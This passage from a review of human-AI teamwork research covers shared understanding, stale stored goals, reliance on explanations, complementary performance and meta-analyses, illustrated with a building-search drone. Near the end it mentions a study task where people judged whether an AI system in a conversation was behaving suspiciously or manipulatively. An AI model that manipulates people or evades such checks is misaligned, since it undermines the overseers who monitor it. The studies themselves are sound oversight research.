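The inference did not significantly change the score. People felt that the agent understood them better (*p* < 0.001), but the effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation. They judged this mostly by whether the agent's actions fitted in with their own. Nobody tested whether people could predict the agent better, so the result does not show whether either side understood the other better.

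Zhang and colleagues had earlier paired the agent with a simple program to test whether the inference was useful. The agent scored 136 with the inference and 115.5 without it. But they ran only ten games of each kind, and the scores varied so much between games that the difference could be due to chance. The inference may therefore have been too weak to help a human partner much either.

Teams did best with no messages and worst when both the person and the agent could send them. Talkative robots had helped in the harder kitchens of the cooking game by Liu and colleagues, but that game paused for discussion, while this one kept running. Most people sent less than one message per game on average, and many found the agent's messages hard to follow while they cooked.

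They could also see what the agent was doing, so they had less need for words. *Let's Think Together!* reports that talking about actions and stating shared goals especially helped teams that included AI. These three-member teams had to divide scarce resources in a simulated emergency response, and a plan for doing that is probably harder to infer from a partner's behaviour than a plan to fry beef.

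### How understanding fades in long projects

Early in the search, the coordinator enters the instruction "floor three first" because a night shift is working there. Twenty minutes later, the whole shift has left. The instruction is still in the drone's goal file, where everyone can read it, but the reason for it no longer applies. A drone that follows it now will waste its battery on empty rooms.

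Lindley and colleagues describe this problem in office and research work that lasts for months, where people and agents rely on stored goals, plans and specifications. They draw on three cases and divide the process into four stages: the team builds enough shared understanding to act, the team acts on it, members' understanding diverges as the work changes, and the team has to rebuild it.

The first is a small scientific team that worked with large biological datasets. Its members and their agents shared a store of notes, definitions and earlier work. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team a series of questions, one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a difference they might not have noticed otherwise. But much of the discussion that settled such differences took place around the screen and was never recorded in the agent's files. When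 members handed over code that an agent had written, they often explained what it did but not the reasons for it.

The second case was a machine-learning research team that relied on quarterly goals, two-week work cycles and regular meetings. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while differing on priorities or on what counted as success. Nobody disagreed openly, so these differences often stayed hidden until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

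For the third, Lindley and colleagues studied themselves. From March to October 2026, they kept their goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in files that agents could read. Their agents consulted the goal files first, but these often weren't updated as the team's thinking changed in meetings and during drafting. The newer reasoning was somewhere in 186 transcripts or in unsaved conversations with agents. The agents had more context than anyone could read and no reliable way to tell which parts still applied.

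Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the framework they built from them. Two of the teams had only four and seven participants, and the third was the researchers' own. The researchers also used AI tools in the analysis. The cases make the problem easy to recognise, but they can't show how common it is or whether the proposed remedies work.

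One proposal is to check a stored goal before any action that relies on it and would be hard to undo or would affect other people's work. Handovers are an obvious time to do this.

Another is to store the reason with the decision, at least where a later reader couldn't judge the decision without it. If the drone's file had read "floor three first, because the night shift is there", anyone who had seen the shift leave could have told that the instruction no longer applied.

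## Whether shared understanding improves joint decisions

Designers who help a coordinator learn that a drone puts speed first and can't detect anyone behind a closed door usually expect the team to make better decisions as a result. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes this reasoning as a causal chain in which explanations help people and agents adapt to each other, and this adaptation builds the shared mental models that good teams need.

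For the building search, the argument has five premises:

1. The drone's report is accurate.
2. The coordinator takes it in.
3. Her mental model of the drone improves.
4. Her reliance then changes in the right cases, so that she overrides more of its errors without rejecting more of its good advice.
5. The joint result improves.

False self-reports undermine the first premise, and crowded displays or badly timed messages undermine the second. The other three can fail even when the first two hold. Someone working with a drone may understand its report about one stairwell without learning which stairwells it tends to misread. She may know this but not think of it in time. Or she may rely on the drone more sensibly than before while the team still does worse than the drone would alone.

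### Appropriate reliance and complementary performance

Appropriate reliance is judged case by case, while complementary performance concerns the total. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing three error rates on the same task, and a team achieves it when

team's error < the smaller of the person's error and the agent's error.

The team may also settle on an answer that neither party first proposed, so complementary performance can involve more than choosing whom to believe.

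Suppose an agent is right in 85 of 100 cases, and anyone who overrides one of its errors always finds the right answer. One person sees the agent's recommendations without explanations, while another reads a persuasive explanation with each recommendation and rarely objects.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rightly overridden, out of 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct answers wrongly overridden, out of 85 | 5 | 1 |
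| Cases where the person agrees with the agent | 87 | 97 |
| Right decisions | 85 + 8 − 5 = 88 | 85 + 2 − 1 = 86 |

Both teams made more right decisions than the agent alone, but the team with the explanation made two fewer than the team without it. A researcher who counted only how often people accepted good advice would have called the explanation a success, since acceptance rose from 80 cases to 84. The harm is greater if accepting a bad route loses ten minutes and rejecting a good one loses one minute. The person without the explanation then loses 75 minutes, and the person with it loses 131.

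Whether either result is complementary depends on how well people do without the agent. If they score 80 alone, both teams are complementary. If they score 90, neither is, and people would do better without the agent. An experiment therefore has to measure the person alone, the agent alone and the two together.

### Learning where an agent fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the third premise in a game. They were interested in an agent's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while a program called Marvin advised them whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and the button paid nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin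 is right, accepting pays only if

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 80%.

The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so nobody could become good at inspecting them. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

On average, workers learned when the agent, Marvin, was wrong, though sometimes slowly. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and took about half the game to work out that colour didn't matter. Workers earned more when one combination of two features described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two such combinations. They earned less when the objects had more features.

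Workers had more trouble with random errors. They still improved when Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group, as long as it was always right about the rest. But when it was also wrong about 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%. The payments may explain part of this, because accepting advice outside the problem group now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less incentive to accept it.

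The third premise therefore holds best for agents whose failures follow a simple rule, and two agents with the same accuracy can make very different teammates. The experiment was small, with only 25 workers in each condition, and its design favored the premise. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn. The button also guaranteed the right answer to a worker who rightly distrusted Marvin, whereas a coordinator who rightly doubts the drone still has to find a safe stairwell.

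A good mental model of an agent can also mislead people after the agent is updated. Bansal and colleagues describe their companion study, in which a more accurate version of an agent could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust it. Suppose the drone misjudges ten stairwells in 100, all with glass walls. The coordinator knows this, checks those ten herself, and the team gets all 100 right. An update fixes the glass problem but makes the drone misjudge six dark stairwells. The drone's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the team's falls from 100% to 94% because she still checks only the glass-walled ones.

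### Explanations and the choice to follow or override

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI system alone would have done even better. They wanted to know whether explanations help when the person and the AI system are about equally good at the task.

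In one study, 1,626 people recruited online judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The study used examples on which the AI system's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions, was close to that of people working alone. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported either the recommended answer or both answers. People could earn a bonus for high accuracy on the reviews, but not by copying every recommendation.

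Every kind of team did better than either the person or the AI system alone. On beer reviews, people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the system alone and 82% for people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any task. On beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%.

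Those averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the recommendation was right and lowered it when the recommendation was wrong. People had become more willing to agree in both cases. On the book reviews, however, the explanations seemed to help even when the AI system was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were ones that people rarely made themselves, so they may have learned to ignore it.

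An attempted fix for this was to show the case for a second answer only when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve. In each set of 50 reviews, 25 recommendations fell below the confidence threshold, but 18 of those were correct, so rejecting them all would have meant rejecting more good advice than bad.

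This experiment is strong evidence against the fourth premise for explanations that argue for an answer. Tatasciore's findings support the same conclusion, since students with a fuller display accepted more good advice but were no better at rejecting bad advice. The first experiment is weaker evidence about confidence figures, because everyone with help saw them and it did not test what they contributed.

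### Two meta-analyses of the joint result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the last premise across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the numbers. Both papers report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the team did better.

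| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |
| Effect of dividing the work | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone, and closer to or above the better party |

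People usually do better with AI help than without it, but the team usually does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The newer analysis has much less evidence for the second finding (171 effects from 54 experiments), because most researchers never tested the AI system by itself. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

The averages cover very different situations. In the 2024 analysis, teams gained 0.46 over the better party when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain was not significantly different from zero.

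The comparison with the better party is also harsh, because researchers identify that party from the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance. When the two parties are nearly equal, the one with the higher score will also tend to be the one that got lucky.

The 2026 result on explanations does not necessarily contradict the 2024 analysis or the experiment with beer reviews, because it compares the team only with people working alone. If the AI system is usually the stronger party, an explanation that makes people follow the AI system more will raise their scores even if it never helps them catch an error. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, though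 a second AI system found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) shows why a strong model is difficult to beat. It tested more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model got 68.9% right, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using software to choose between the two answers based on how confident each party was raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

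The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on only about 78% of them. The software could not identify the questions where only the people were right, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

On the questions where the model was least confident, people also saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points (not a significant change) on those it got wrong. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

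### Replies to the negative results

Most of these experiments arguably did not study teams. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made a final decision after receiving input from an algorithm, so there was usually nothing to plan together and little to learn about each other. Wang and colleagues also found that researchers had neglected how human-agent teams form and how they improve over long periods. This limits what the negative results show about teams, but it isn't evidence that shared understanding improves their decisions.

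More interaction can also lower a team's performance. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which an agent analysed archaeological data alone or with one or two partners. The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one partner and 0.63 with two. The three-member teams exchanged more messages but often failed to change their answer in response to a useful remark. When these teams first wrote down who knew what and chose which actions needed whose approval, their score rose by 0.13 to about 0.76.

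That result is encouraging for practical shared understanding of who knows what and who checks what. But language models played the "human" partners. Models don't get tired or skim requests for approval, so the gain may be smaller with real people.

Another reply is that most explanations argue for an answer without giving the person a way to check it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant designed to let people check its answers. When a debtor never responds in a debt case, a court can rule for the company claiming the debt, but only if the company's papers meet certain requirements. The assistant marked whether each of seven requirements was met and linked each answer to highlighted passages in the court files.

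The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training in the legal requirements and had each review 12 cases. Half of them used the assistant. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time on each requirement. When checking whether the company was asking for more than it had originally claimed, they caught 17 of 18 faulty requests, compared with 11 without it. They also corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have caught.

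The team was more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Averaged over all seven, unaided students got about 88% right, the assistant 93% and the team 94%. The difference between the team and the assistant was not statistically significant. Students on the team could look up the evidence in seconds, but none used the assistant without its citations, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused the improvement. Still, this is one of the better results for a team whose agent is more accurate than the people working with it.

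The third reply is that researchers often chose tasks where the AI system was far ahead. These examples run from the largest lead to a task where people were ahead:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Guessing income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | Bansal and colleagues |
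| Reviewing default judgments | 88% | 93% | 94% | Worledge and colleagues |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone only on tasks where the AI was behind the human or less than about five points ahead. Six hand-picked tasks don't establish a threshold, but the results fit the pattern in the 2024 analysis. This reply explains the old failures rather well, but it is less reassuring each year because the AI is far ahead on more and more tasks.

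### Onboarding, deciding first and dividing the work

If people misjudge where an agent fails, developers can tell them before they start working with it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and give users short descriptions of the results. A description of the drone might be, "Reads 97 of 100 dry stairwells correctly, but only 60 of 100 with standing water." Unlike an explanation of a single recommendation, this lets the coordinator learn when to doubt the drone before it recommends anything.

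For this kind of onboarding, developers have to spend time testing the system and users have to spend time in training. The experiments with Marvin suggest that it works only for failures the developers have found and can describe simply. When an update changes where the system makes errors, the earlier training is no longer accurate, so the developers have to test again and tell users what has changed.

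Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, such as making people give their own answer before they see the agent's. Xu and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found in 2021 that these functions can reduce over-reliance. For example, a coordinator who has already judged a stairwell unsafe will at least notice when the drone disagrees.

The prompt would presumably cancel the court's time saving. The unaided law students took about 49 seconds per requirement and those with the assistant about 37, but students who had to decide first would probably need the full 49 seconds plus time to compare answers. The prompt could also worsen under-reliance, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it against better advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. It therefore makes sense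 to save the prompt for decisions where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depends on the task. Its first experiment revealed the AI system's prediction and explanation at separate stages, so the researchers could see what each changed. A team choosing between designs could test them the same way on its own cases.

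A third design gives each party a different part of the job, which avoids the choice between accepting and overriding. The 2026 meta-analysis links this design to better results, but the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain over the better party working alone (0.22) was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split its hardest questions into subtasks and send people the subtasks in which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but fell by about 42 points on one set of difficult science questions and didn't change on deception tasks. In the deception tasks, people had to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and sent people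 no questions about the AI system's behaviour. Similarly, a drone that split "Is floor three safe?" into questions about single rooms could leave out the ceiling that spans them all.

### What people can add when the agent is stronger

The person without explanations in the first example overrode 8 of the agent's 15 errors (53%) and 5 of its 85 correct answers (6%). Suppose she keeps these rates while the agent improves:

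| Agent alone | Errors she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 8 | 5 | 88 |
| 95 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 92 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 94 |

The person's input stops improving joint decisions when the agent is right about 90% of the time. Her judgment is no worse than before, but she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the research that on decision tasks where the AI system is already stronger, the person's contribution has repeatedly been negative unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

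However, counting right answers leaves out part of the coordinator's work. The researchers in these experiments fixed the task and the right answers beforehand, so nobody could earn credit for choosing a better goal. Tong notes that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people and computers working as partners, gave people the jobs of setting goals, determining criteria and evaluating results. Even an agent that judges stairwells better than the coordinator can't learn from its camera how much delay she would accept to have every room searched. If she knows that the agent weighs a blocked route differently than she does, she can apply her own priorities to its estimate, as she did with the accurate drone.

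She may also have information the agent lacks, as when a crew had cooled the hot corridor that the drone was still avoiding. If she can see what the agent has taken into account, she can correct it without being better at its job, like Mercado's students.

People and agents can also notice different things in the same material. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model scored 19 points higher than people overall, but people scored slightly higher on one of the deception tasks (83% against 82%). On that task, people tended to catch attempts to manipulate someone, while the model caught technical threats. A team could therefore have people check for manipulation and the model check for technical threats. But the team could not rely on the model to flag when it needed help, because its confidence on the deception tasks distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

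Catching rare errors is the hardest of these jobs to justify by accuracy alone, but the errors may be serious enough to justify it. Suppose accepting a bad route loses 20 minutes and rejecting a good one loses one minute. The agent that is right 99 times in 100 loses 20 minutes over 100 decisions by itself. If the coordinator overrides it at her usual rates, the expected loss falls to about 15 minutes, even though the team makes more mistakes.

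She can do better than that if checking is easy. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than she could produce one. She can quickly check "Rubble on the second landing" because the drone can send a picture. "Nobody in room 12" is harder to check, because a picture of an empty floor doesn't show whether anyone is behind the cupboard, and she could be sure only by sending someone in.
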